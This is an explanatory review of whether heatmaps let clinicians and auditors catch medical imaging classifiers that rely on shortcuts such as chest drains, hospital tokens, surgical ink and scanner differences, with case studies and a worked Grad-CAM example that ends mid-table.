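# Do heatmaps help clinicians catch medical imaging models that rely on shortcuts?

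## Shortcuts, heatmaps and what a clinician is asked to catch

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) described a model that detected pneumothorax much better when a drain was visible, so it did worst on patients who hadn't been treated yet.

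Their model was an image classifier, a program that scores how likely an image is to show some condition. Developers build one by feeding a neural network many thousands of images, each with a training label (the answer the network should learn to give), and adjusting the network until its scores match the labels. For some large collections of chest X-rays, the labels come from software that searches the written radiology reports for disease names. Such a label records that the patient had a pneumothorax, but not whether a doctor had already put in a drain.

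Developers then report how often the model is right. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it clears. Both depend on the threshold score for flagging a case. The AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random disease-free one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and Aktas (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for practising radiologists, that all these figures measure outcomes but not the reasoning behind them.

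A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, so a model that uses it fails where that link is absent. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trace shortcuts to imaging protocols, scanner artefacts, demographic imbalances and hospital workflow. The drain is an example of a workflow shortcut. Training does not discourage a model from using it, because any feature that separates the labels is good enough. Newer models still have this problem. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained by someone else on a broad collection of images, and add a small classifier on top. Kina and Petersen (2026) argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that if the large network can detect the drain and the drain goes with the label,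 nothing stops the small classifier from using it.

### Why a shortcut survives ordinary testing

Developers normally set aside a random share of their images before training and test the finished model on those. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same correlations in both sets. If chest drains often appear alongside pneumothorax in the training images, they will in the test images too.

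*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy problem in which a small network learns to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are always at the top left or bottom right, and the stars are bigger. The network can therefore solve the task by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. Finding out which rule it learned requires pictures that break the pattern, because all three rules give the right answer on pictures with the same layout. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

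The drain works the same way. Suppose it appears in three quarters of the pneumothorax images and one quarter of the others, roughly the mix that Kina and Petersen built into one of their training sets. On test images with the same mix, a model that detects only the drain would have a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 75% and an AUC of 0.75 (counting ties as half). If drains were equally common in patients with and without the disease, its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance. If the mix were reversed, a possibility that Müller and Berens take seriously, the AUC would fall to 0.25. In all three cases, the model would have zero sensitivity among patients with untreated pneumothorax, because they have no drain.

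A real model will usually combine the drain with some genuine signs of disease. This raises its AUC further, but the overall figure doesn't show how much of it came from the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such results "falsely reassuring" because the larger group of cases dominates the average, and nobody sees the model failing on the smaller group unless those cases have been labelled. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) repeats the warning for recent models that learn from images and reports together.

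Images from another hospital help reveal some shortcuts but not others. A metal marker that one hospital places on its X-rays loses its predictive value elsewhere, but a drain mostly remains predictive because other hospitals put drains in the same kind of patient.

### What a heatmap offers

A display of what the model used might reveal a shortcut that the test score cannot. A visual explanation is any display in the space of the input image that is meant to show what the model used. The most common kind is the heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, which is a coloured overlay showing how much each region or pixel influenced the model's output. Some methods calculate this influence by working backwards through the network from the output, and others cover parts of the image and record how the score changes. A patch of red on the drain would suggest that the drain, rather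 than the edge of the collapsed lung, had raised the score.

Two properties of a heatmap are easily confused: plausibility, which is how well it fits what a clinician expects to see, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading the patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights this text is implausible as a picture of a tumour, but it correctly shows the shortcut that a clinician would need to find. The bad outcome is a plausible but unfaithful map, which highlights the lesion when the model based its score on something else. Durak and colleagues note that nobody can tell such a map from a faithful one by looking at it.

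Lago and colleagues propose checking a heatmap method for consistency, then plausibility, then faithfulness, before asking medical experts whether it is useful. That order saves experts' time and makes sense if the model is sound, but it seems risky if the purpose is to find shortcuts. If a model relies on the drain, a faithful method will produce implausible maps, and the plausibility check could reject the method before any clinician sees them.

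### Auditing a model and judging one prediction

When people say that heatmaps let clinicians catch a bad model, they may have either of two jobs in mind.

An auditor evaluates the model as a whole before release, using many images with reference answers and without time pressure. One heatmap with red on a drain means little, but red on the drain in most of the positive cases is a finding, and the auditor can follow it up by testing the model separately on images with and without drains. The audit ends in a decision to release the model, retrain it, restrict its use or reject it.

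At the point of care, a clinician has one patient's image and its heatmap, and must decide whether to rely on the model's output without yet knowing the right answer. An odd-looking heatmap might reveal a faulty model or be a fluke of that image, and the clinician has no other cases to compare it with.

When a model relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, the harmful error is missing a pneumothorax in a patient without a drain. That patient's X-ray has no drain for the heatmap to highlight, so the map may well look unremarkable. The heatmap can highlight a drain only in patients who already have one, where the model's answer is often right and matters least. An auditor who compares X-rays from both groups can work out that the model relies on drains, but a clinician looking only at the X-ray with the missed pneumothorax probably can't.

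Lago and colleagues similarly distinguish developers, who want explanations to help them debug a model, from users, who want to know whether to rely on an output. Most research with users has concerned individual cases. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) sorted 82 user studies of all kinds of explanation, not only heatmaps, by purpose. Fifty dealt with decision support, 24 with judging whether a system was capable enough, three with improving a model, and one with auditing, which the review defines as checking compliance with standards of fairness, security and privacy. An audit for shortcuts shares elements with the last three purposes, so there is less research on it than the total suggests.

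Several reviewers think explanations belong in the audit. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* (2026) calls debugging and sanity checking their most defensible role, but adds that passing such a check does not prove a model will work at other institutions. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam warned in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that explanations can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients, and they argued against requiring explainability for clinical use.

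### From the map to a decision

A heatmap protects anyone from a shortcut only if it shows the shortcut and the reader notices it, recognises it as a fault, and then discounts the advice or rejects the model. Even if each of these four steps is likely to succeed, the whole chain may not be. For example, if each step succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, all four succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80% is invented, but the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step, whatever the real numbers are.

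A heatmap can fail to show a shortcut because the method is unfaithful to the model, or because the shortcut has no particular place in the image. Pedersen and colleagues distinguish localised shortcuts, such as drains, from diffuse ones, such as the noise pattern of a particular scanner. A heatmap can highlight a drain, but scanner noise covers the whole image. Localised shortcuts can also be hard to tell apart from the disease, because a drain often runs close to the collapsed lung and a coarse patch of colour may cover both.

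A clinician looking for disease will look at the lungs, and a faint patch of colour on a marker in the corner competes for attention with everything else on the screen. According to Durak and colleagues, the position of the display, the opacity of the overlay and the prominence of any warnings can change how a clinician responds, whether or not the explanation is accurate.

A reader may see that the heatmap highlights the drain and still not think anything is wrong. The heatmap marks a place without giving a reason, so the reader has to supply one. Often a charitable reason is available, such as that the drain is there because the lung collapsed, so it makes sense that the model would use it. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2023), a review, attributes this to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring interpretations that fit what one already believes. To recognise the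 fault, the reader has to know both that a drain is treatment, not disease, and that a model can score well by detecting treatment alone. Radiologists know the first, but whether they know the second depends on their training.

The reader then has to discount the model's advice, which means reading the image as if the model had given no output. Reversing the output would be a mistake, because a patient with a drain may well have a pneumothorax, whatever the model used to get there. People find it hard to set aside an answer they have already seen. Even a reader who doubts the heatmap can over-rely on the model, which means following its advice when it is wrong. Much of the literature calls this automation bias. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, the human overseer of a high-risk system is expected to remain aware of automation bias, to interpret the output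 correctly with the tools available, and to be able to disregard or override it. Durak and colleagues report a postponement, so these duties apply to AI in medical devices only from 2 August 2028. In an audit, the obstacle is more likely to be institutional, since the person who spots the drain may not have the authority to stop the purchase.

A careful clinician may also reject good advice if an unfaithful heatmap highlights the edge of the image when the model is relying on the lung.

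### The case for heatmaps, and the worry

A developer can add heatmaps to a finished model without retraining it or labelling anything new. The usual alternative is for an expert to mark which test images contain a drain or a marker, or came from a particular scanner, and then score the model on each group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that marking groups in advance takes a great deal of work and offers no protection against a group that nobody thought to mark. A heatmap doesn't require anyone to guess what to look for, so it could in principle highlight something nobody had considered.

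It also shows the evidence to people who know anatomy. A radiologist can recognise a bright line across the chest as a drain and knows that doctors insert drains after the diagnosis, which an engineer may not. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that explanations in general let physicians check a prediction against medical knowledge and detect a model's reliance on artefacts or on the peculiarities of an institution. This is probably the best reason to involve clinicians at all. Without some display of what the model used, they have little to apply their knowledge to beyond the model's mistakes.

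Most heatmaps a clinician sees may look fine, and each may add a little unwarranted confidence in the model. How much confidence a good-looking map deserves depends on how often a flawed model would produce one. In a made-up example, a sound model puts the red on the diseased area in 80 cases out of 100, and a model that relies on a shortcut does so in 60. A clinician who started at 50% confidence that the model was sound should move only to about 57% after seeing one well-placed map. But if sound models put the red on a drain in 2 cases out of 100 and flawed ones do so in 30, a single such map should lower the clinician's confidence from 50% to about 6%.

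A heatmap can be strong evidence against a model but only weak evidence for it, and readers who weigh the two equally will trust the model too much. If the method produces much the same picture whatever the model has learned, the heatmap is not evidence either way, though it may be just as persuasive. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer rigorous validation, both inside and outside the hospital that supplied the data. This avoids false reassurance from a plausible heatmap, but a shortcut like the drain accompanies the disease in other hospitals too, so someone still has to suspect it before they can test the model separately on patients with and without one.

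## The shortcuts an auditor has to find

In most of the well-documented cases, somebody suspected the shortcut before anyone looked at a heatmap. Many of these cases date from 2018 to 2021 and involve networks that few developers would choose today, but researchers still test new models for the same shortcuts, as Kina and Petersen did with chest drains in 2026. How each shortcut was found matters here as much as the damage it did, because it shows what the heatmaps contributed.

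### Hospital tokens and pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images with a pneumonia label was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

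A model can get much of the way to 0.931 without using any information from the lungs. Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 images, 30% of them with the disease, and hospital B supplies 1,000, 2% of them with the disease. A model that detects only the hospital gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low one. The 320 diseased images (300 + 20) and 1,680 disease-free images (700 + 980) form 537,600 possible pairs of one diseased and one disease-free image.

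- In 294,000 pairs (300 × 980), the diseased image is from A and the other is from B, so the model ranks them correctly.
- In 14,000 pairs (20 × 700), it is the other way round and the model gets them wrong.
- In the remaining 229,600 pairs, both images come from the same hospital and tie, so each pair counts as half.

The AUC is therefore (294,000 + 114,800) ÷ 537,600, or about 0.76. Within either hospital it is 0.5, because all the scores there are equal.

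After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, Zech and colleagues did the same calculation for their own test images. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. That AUC is higher than in the example mainly because the NIH supplied nearly three quarters of the test images, and almost all of those were free of pneumonia.

They also tested the pooled network on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. Its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, compared with 0.802 and 0.750 for networks trained and tested at that hospital alone. So pooling the data hardly changed how well the network found pneumonia within a hospital, and the jump to 0.931 came from the difference between the hospitals.

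To check this, they built training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia but the split between the hospitals varied. With 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, and the 0.641 could plausibly be anything from 0.55 to 0.73. But all four unbalanced training sets they tried raised the pooled AUC and lowered Indiana's.

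Zech and colleagues' heatmaps highlight a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right. The token looks different from hospital to hospital. The heatmaps come from a second network trained to identify the hospital, not from the pneumonia network. This second network was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The heatmaps are good evidence that the token helps identify the hospital, but only indirect evidence that the pneumonia network used it.

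Even the network that identified hospitals could do so without the token. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. The token stood out on the heatmaps only after they subtracted the average level of the whole image. A reader who sees the bright spot on the finished map could easily conclude that covering the token would solve the problem.

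Zech and colleagues found another shortcut without any heatmap. Another network sorted Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into those from the wards and those from the emergency department, and made no mistakes in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so telling the departments apart could also help a pneumonia model. They learned how the network did it only when they went through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white inverted and with distinctive text.

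### Chest drains and pneumothorax

In the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a radiologist reviewed the pneumothorax cases that a network trained on NIH images had missed and noticed that many had no chest drain. A radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, which appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax images. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

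None of this involved heatmaps. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic alternative, in which an algorithm grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with many errors and 84% of those in the group with few. This difference is a strong hint, but a person would still have to look at the two groups and realise that the drain separated them.

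*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Two data science students with no background in medical imaging learned what drains look like and labelled images until they had 300 pneumothorax cases with a drain. Each test compared 300 pneumothorax images with 300 disease-free images without drains. The AUC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax cases had drains, 0.81 when half did, and 0.77 when none did.

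A model that detected only drains would have scored 1.0 on the first test and 0.5 on the second, so these networks must also have learned some real signs of a collapsed lung. Going from 4,000 to 24,000 training images improved results on both kinds of case but only narrowed the gap between them from about 10 points of AUC to 8.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues then tested the same networks on NIH images. The AUC fell to 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without, so the gap nearly doubled. In this external test (on data from a hospital that supplied no training data), the overall AUC fell to 0.74, so an auditor would have known that something was wrong but not that the networks were using a shortcut. Drains still helped the networks a great deal at the new hospital, and only a subgroup test, with separate results for images with and without drains, could show that.

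A gap between subgroups doesn't prove that a model relies on the drain, since lungs that needed a drain might be easier to diagnose for other reasons. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) has better evidence. It used slice discovery, meaning software that searches for groups of similar images on which a model does badly, and again found that drains separated the groups on which the model did well from those on which it did badly. It also found that even among patients without pneumothorax, the model's scores for the disease were higher when a drain was visible, which can't be explained by easier cases of the disease.

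All of this work needs drain labels, which are scarce. CheXpert has none, so Kina and Petersen trained a drain detector on a small labelled subset and discarded the images it was unsure about. Pedersen and colleagues found signs of drain shortcuts by probing the layers of a newer model called MedCLIP. When they inspected five images by eye, they found that the automatic labels had missed a drain in three. The gap they measured was small (an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without), and it is hard to interpret with labels like these.

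### Surgical ink on skin lesions

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how this ink affected a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 benign moles), drew on the skin, and photographed them again. Because the same lesion appears in both pictures, this design isolates the effect of the ink better than comparing patients with and without a drain.

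Without ink, the classifier had a specificity of 84.1%, or 17 false alarms among the 107 benign moles. With ink, specificity fell to 45.8%, or 58 false alarms. When Winkler and colleagues cropped the pictures to the lesion, specificity was 97.2%, or three false alarms. The classifier did better on the cropped pictures than on the unmarked ones, so something else around the lesion may have misled it too.

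The AUC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922. Ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, so their ranking changed only a little, but many benign moles crossed the threshold. An auditor who looked only at the AUC would have seen a slight decline and missed that the device now classified more than half of all benign moles as suspicious.

Something similar can happen when a model moves between hospitals. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on NIH images and tested it on images from Stanford. Its AUC for oedema (fluid in the lungs) was still above 0.82, but its sensitivity at the original threshold dropped from 42.4% to 0.8%.

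Winkler and colleagues made heatmaps that linked the ink to the false alarms. But they had already chosen to draw on the skin, so the maps supported a suspicion they had from the start. The paired photographs would have been convincing without the maps. It is less certain why the classifier had learned to associate ink with melanoma. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on the melanomas in its training images, which seems likely because doctors mark the lesions they are worried about.

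### Scanners and hip fractures

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. Each X-ray came with five facts about the patient, such as age and whether they had recently fallen, and 14 about the hospital's procedures, such as which scanner took the image and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

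Their network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They could also use the same image features to predict the scanner model, with an AUC of 1.00, and how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray, with an AUC of 0.79, about the same as for fracture. Without the image, the facts about hospital procedures that were known when the X-ray was taken predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

To test whether the network was exploiting this, Badgeley and colleagues built matched test sets. They paired each of the 207 fracture images in the test data with a fracture-free image as similar as possible on the recorded facts, so that those facts could no longer separate the two groups. Matching on age and sex barely changed the AUC (0.76), so an auditor who matched only on those would have passed the model. Matching on all the patient facts lowered the AUC to 0.67, and adding the hospital procedures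 lowered it to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

To check whether such close matching would make any model look bad, Badgeley and colleagues repeated the exercise on another hip fracture model, which Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching, although there were fewer recorded facts to match on. The Australian model first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept it at high resolution, and its developers had far more fractures to train it on.

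The Mount Sinai model was also unusually crude. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers. The scanner predicted eight of those numbers better than any other recorded fact did. This result shows how completely a model can depend on the circumstances in which an image was taken, but it is weak evidence about how often well-made models do.

The paper on the fracture model reported no heatmaps, and it is hard to see how one would have helped, because the whole image differs from one scanner to another. A heatmap that happened to highlight the hip would have reassured a radiologist.

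### COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, researchers published many models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays, often with near-perfect results. Images of the new disease were scarce, so developers commonly took all their COVID-19 cases from one collection and all their other cases from another. In the earlier example, this would be like every patient at hospital A having the disease and none at hospital B having it, so a model that detects only the hospital would reach an AUC of 1.

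DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, at the University of Washington, audited models of this kind in 2021. They trained networks using published methods and tested them on images from elsewhere, where accuracy fell by half, according to the Allen School (2021), the university's computer science school. They found this drop first and then used heatmaps to pin down the shortcuts, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. They then confirmed these leads by editing the images.

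This is probably the strongest of the well-known cases for heatmaps. The external test had shown that the models were relying on something other than the disease, and the maps narrowed that down to a short list of things to check. But Janizek, quoted by the Allen School, warned that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many. A clinician with a single X-ray may well get one of the maps that highlight the lungs.

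Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, retrained three published models on COVIDx, the most widely used public collection, to distinguish between COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. The models were right 86% to 88% of the time on COVIDx test images and 22% to 45% on two outside sets, one of them from hospitals in Leeds. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

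They also arranged a clinical review of 500 heatmaps from the COVIDx test images, on which the models still appeared excellent. Many of the maps highlighted bone and soft tissue instead of the hazy patches in both lungs that are typical of COVID-19. One of these maps accompanied a correct answer that the model had given a 94% probability. The heatmaps therefore provided a warning that testing on COVIDx alone could not have provided, without requiring data from another hospital.

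The maps didn't identify the cause. Harkness and colleagues found two likely shortcuts by examining the data directly. Images from one COVID-19 source had disc-shaped markers, and almost all the X-rays of children were in the groups without COVID-19. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, notes that most of the published papers had used children aged one to five as their comparison group. A model trained on such data could do well by telling small children from adults. That might be why the maps highlighted bone so often, but a highlighted rib could have many other explanations.

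They also found that only 264 of the 4,305 "pneumonia" images from the collection's main source had originally carried that label. Some of the fall in accuracy on outside data must come from wrong labels like these rather than from shortcuts.

Better data made the problem less glaring but did not remove it. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection* (Harkness, Frangi and colleagues, 2024) reports on ten models trained on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospitals, each of which could supply both positive and negative cases. The models' AUCs were 0.65 to 0.78 in Leeds, which supplied no training images, and 0.59 to 0.71 at a hospital in Granada, Spain.

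One suspected shortcut in this benchmark was the direction of the X-ray beam. Staff normally take a chest X-ray from back to front, but they take it from front to back if the patient is too ill to get into position. Of the COVID-19 images in the training data, 83% were front-to-back, compared with 65% of the others, and the best model raised more false alarms on front-to-back images. All the Spanish images were back-to-front, and the same model's sensitivity on them was 30%, compared with 65% in Leeds. A model that treated the front-to-back view as a sign of COVID-19 would show both patterns. But the Spanish hospital also defined a COVID-19 case more narrowly, so the lower sensitivity there doesn't prove that the model used this shortcut.

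The heatmaps for the best model can be interpreted in two ways. Grad-CAM, a common method that produces a coarse map, mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Harkness and colleagues describe these regions as clinically relevant in their results, but in their discussion they cite the highlighted heart borders as evidence of a shortcut, because that part of the image changes a lot with the direction of the beam. Both interpretations are reasonable, and nothing in the map favours one over the other. A second method with finer detail also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations on the image, so whether a reader saw a shortcut depended partly on the method.

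Harkness and colleagues then retrained the three best models on images cropped to the lungs, which should have removed most annotations. Performance in Leeds fell slightly, and the best model raised false alarms on front-to-back images more often. Cropping can remove a marker at the edge of an image, but it doesn't change the direction in which the beam passed through the chest.

### What a heatmap could highlight in each case

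These shortcuts fall into three types, according to where a faithful heatmap would put its colour.

**Small visible objects away from the disease** are the easiest shortcuts to find. Metal tokens, disc-shaped markers, arrows and text have a definite position, and a radiologist would not expect pneumonia in the corner of an X-ray. In principle, a computer could check for these shortcuts by measuring how much of the heatmap's colour falls outside the body.

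Chapagai and colleagues ran a similar test. For 303,768 predictions from each of two models, they measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest, and checked whether this measure helped to spot wrong answers at the training hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Adding it to the model's own confidence raised the AUC for spotting errors by at most 0.011. In Hanoi, 57% of one model's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half that the model was most confident about cut this to 42%, while keeping the half with heatmaps most concentrated on the chest cut it only to 50%. The study shows that a heatmap concentrated on the chest is a poor reason to believe an individual answer. It doesn't show that heatmaps would miss a token, because it counted errors of every kind and most probably had nothing to do with tokens.

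**Objects beside the disease** are harder to find. A chest drain lies inside the chest, so a check like that one would count heat on the drain in the model's favour. A coarse map may also cover both the drain and the collapsed lung, and Zech and colleagues' maps had only seven regions across and seven down. Surgical ink is also close to the lesion, but it has a distinctive colour and usually doesn't cover the lesion, so a detailed map can separate the two. The wires and tubes in the COVID-19 benchmark are somewhere between the drain and the ink in difficulty.

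**Diffuse cues**, such as the scanner, inverted greys, blur, the direction of the beam, and the patient's age or sex, have no location for a heatmap to highlight. The heatmap still colours some part of the image, and a reader will tend to look for a reason in the anatomy there. People can't see some of these cues anyway. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) points out that networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, while clinicians generally can't say which features would allow it.

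They propose comparing heatmaps across many images. They train one model to predict sex and another to predict the disease from data balanced by sex, then make heatmaps for both and for the audited model. They divide every image into regions and rank the regions by their average importance to each model. If the audited model's ranking resembles the sex model's more than would be expected from the balanced model, the audited model is probably using sex as a shortcut. In their experiments, the method could also distinguish localised shortcuts from diffuse ones. It reveals more than looking at heatmaps one at a time, but the auditor has to identify sex as a possible shortcut beforehand and have every patient's sex on record.

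Subgroup tests have the same limit. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that splitting the test data by recorded attributes cannot reveal a problem in the image signal that nobody recorded. Badgeley and colleagues could expose the shortcuts in their hip fracture model only because Mount Sinai had recorded the scanner, the department and the urgency of each order.

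A shortcut can also belong to more than one type. In the pneumonia study, the hospital was a diffuse cue that came with a small visible token. An auditor who saw the token on a heatmap and covered it up would have left most of the shortcut in place.

| Case | Shortcut | Type | How people found it | What heatmaps added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, 2018 | Hospital | Diffuse cue, plus a small visible object (metal token) | Tests inside and outside the training hospitals; training sets with altered disease rates | Showed the token, but in a separate network that named the hospital |
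| Pneumonia, 2018 | Hospital department | Diffuse cue (inverted greys), plus text on the image | Looking through the images by hand | Nothing |
| Pneumothorax, 2019 and 2022 | Chest drain | Object beside the disease | A radiologist's review of missed cases, then subgroup tests | Nothing |
| Melanoma, 2019 | Surgical ink | Object beside the disease | Photographs of the same lesions with and without ink | Supported an existing suspicion |
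| Hip fracture, 2019 | Scanner, other hospital procedures and patient attributes | Diffuse cue | Test sets matched on recorded facts | Nothing |
| COVID-19, University of Washington audit, 2021 | Text, arrows, image corners | Small visible objects | External test, then heatmaps, then edited images | Suggested which features to check |
| COVID-19, COVIDx models, 2021 | Probably disc-shaped markers and patients' age | Small visible object; diffuse cue | External tests and inspection of the data | Warned of a problem without identifying the cause |
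| COVID-19, British benchmark, 2024 | Probably beam direction, wires, tubes and annotations | All three types | Error rates by beam direction, and heatmaps | Showed wires, tubes and annotations; ambiguous about beam direction |

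## Making a heatmap and checking that it depends on the model

Harkness and colleagues applied two heatmap methods to the same COVID-19 model and got different maps because each method calculates something different. Before interpreting a map, a reader has to know what its colours measure, and somebody has to check that the colours depend on what the model learned.

### Gradients

A model computes its score from the image's pixel values. One way to measure a pixel's influence is to calculate how quickly the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This rate is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel. Software can calculate it for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network, and the simplest heatmap colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

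*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model with two input pixels and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), whatever the values of x₁ and x₂. If w₂ is 5, the second pixel gets a gradient of 5 even in an image where it is black (0) and adds nothing to the score. A gradient map therefore shows which pixels would change the score if they changed slightly, and these may not be the pixels that contributed to the score for that image.

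Raw gradient maps are often speckled. To smooth them, SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. MICCAI's *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial built around a small pneumonia classifier, uses 20 copies.

Gradients also miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 up to a brightness of 2. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero, although the pixel produced the whole score. Integrated gradients gets around this by starting from a baseline image, often plain black or grey, and turning it into the real image in small steps:

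attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average gradient for pixel i on the way from b to x)

Here xᵢ is the pixel's value in the real image x, and bᵢ is its value in the baseline b. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from b to x and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in brightness, 2, gives the pixel an attribution of 1. As *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* explains, the attributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between the scores for the image and the baseline.

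The baseline affects which pixels the map can highlight. With a black baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for any black pixel, so that pixel gets no colour however much the model relies on it. The air in a pneumothorax is nearly black on an X-ray and a chest drain is bright, so the map could highlight the drain more than the pneumothorax even if the model used both.

### Grad-CAM, with a worked example

A convolutional network passes the image through successive layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, which is a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, calculate gradients for the feature maps of the last such layer instead of for the pixels. Filters in that layer respond to larger structures than early filters do, and their feature maps still keep a rough record of position. The method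 has two steps:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aₖ)

In the first line, c is the class to explain, such as pneumonia, and yᶜ is the model's raw score for it, before the network converts scores into probabilities. Aₖ is the feature map of filter k, Aₖ(i, j) is its value in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The term ∂yᶜ/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the gradient of the score with respect to that value. The weight αₖᶜ is the average of these gradients over all cells, so it measures how much filter k matters to the score. The second line multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero to give the finished map, Lᶜ.

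Suppose an X-ray has a metal token at the top left and ribs at the bottom right, and the model's last layer has two filters. Filter 1 responds to bright lines and filter 2 responds to normal lung texture. The average gradient is (2 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5 for filter 1 and −0.2 for filter 2.

| Position | A₁ | Gradient for A₁ | A₂ | Gradient for A₂ | 0.5 × A₁ − 0.2 × A₂ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
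| Top left (token) | 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom right (ribs) | 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

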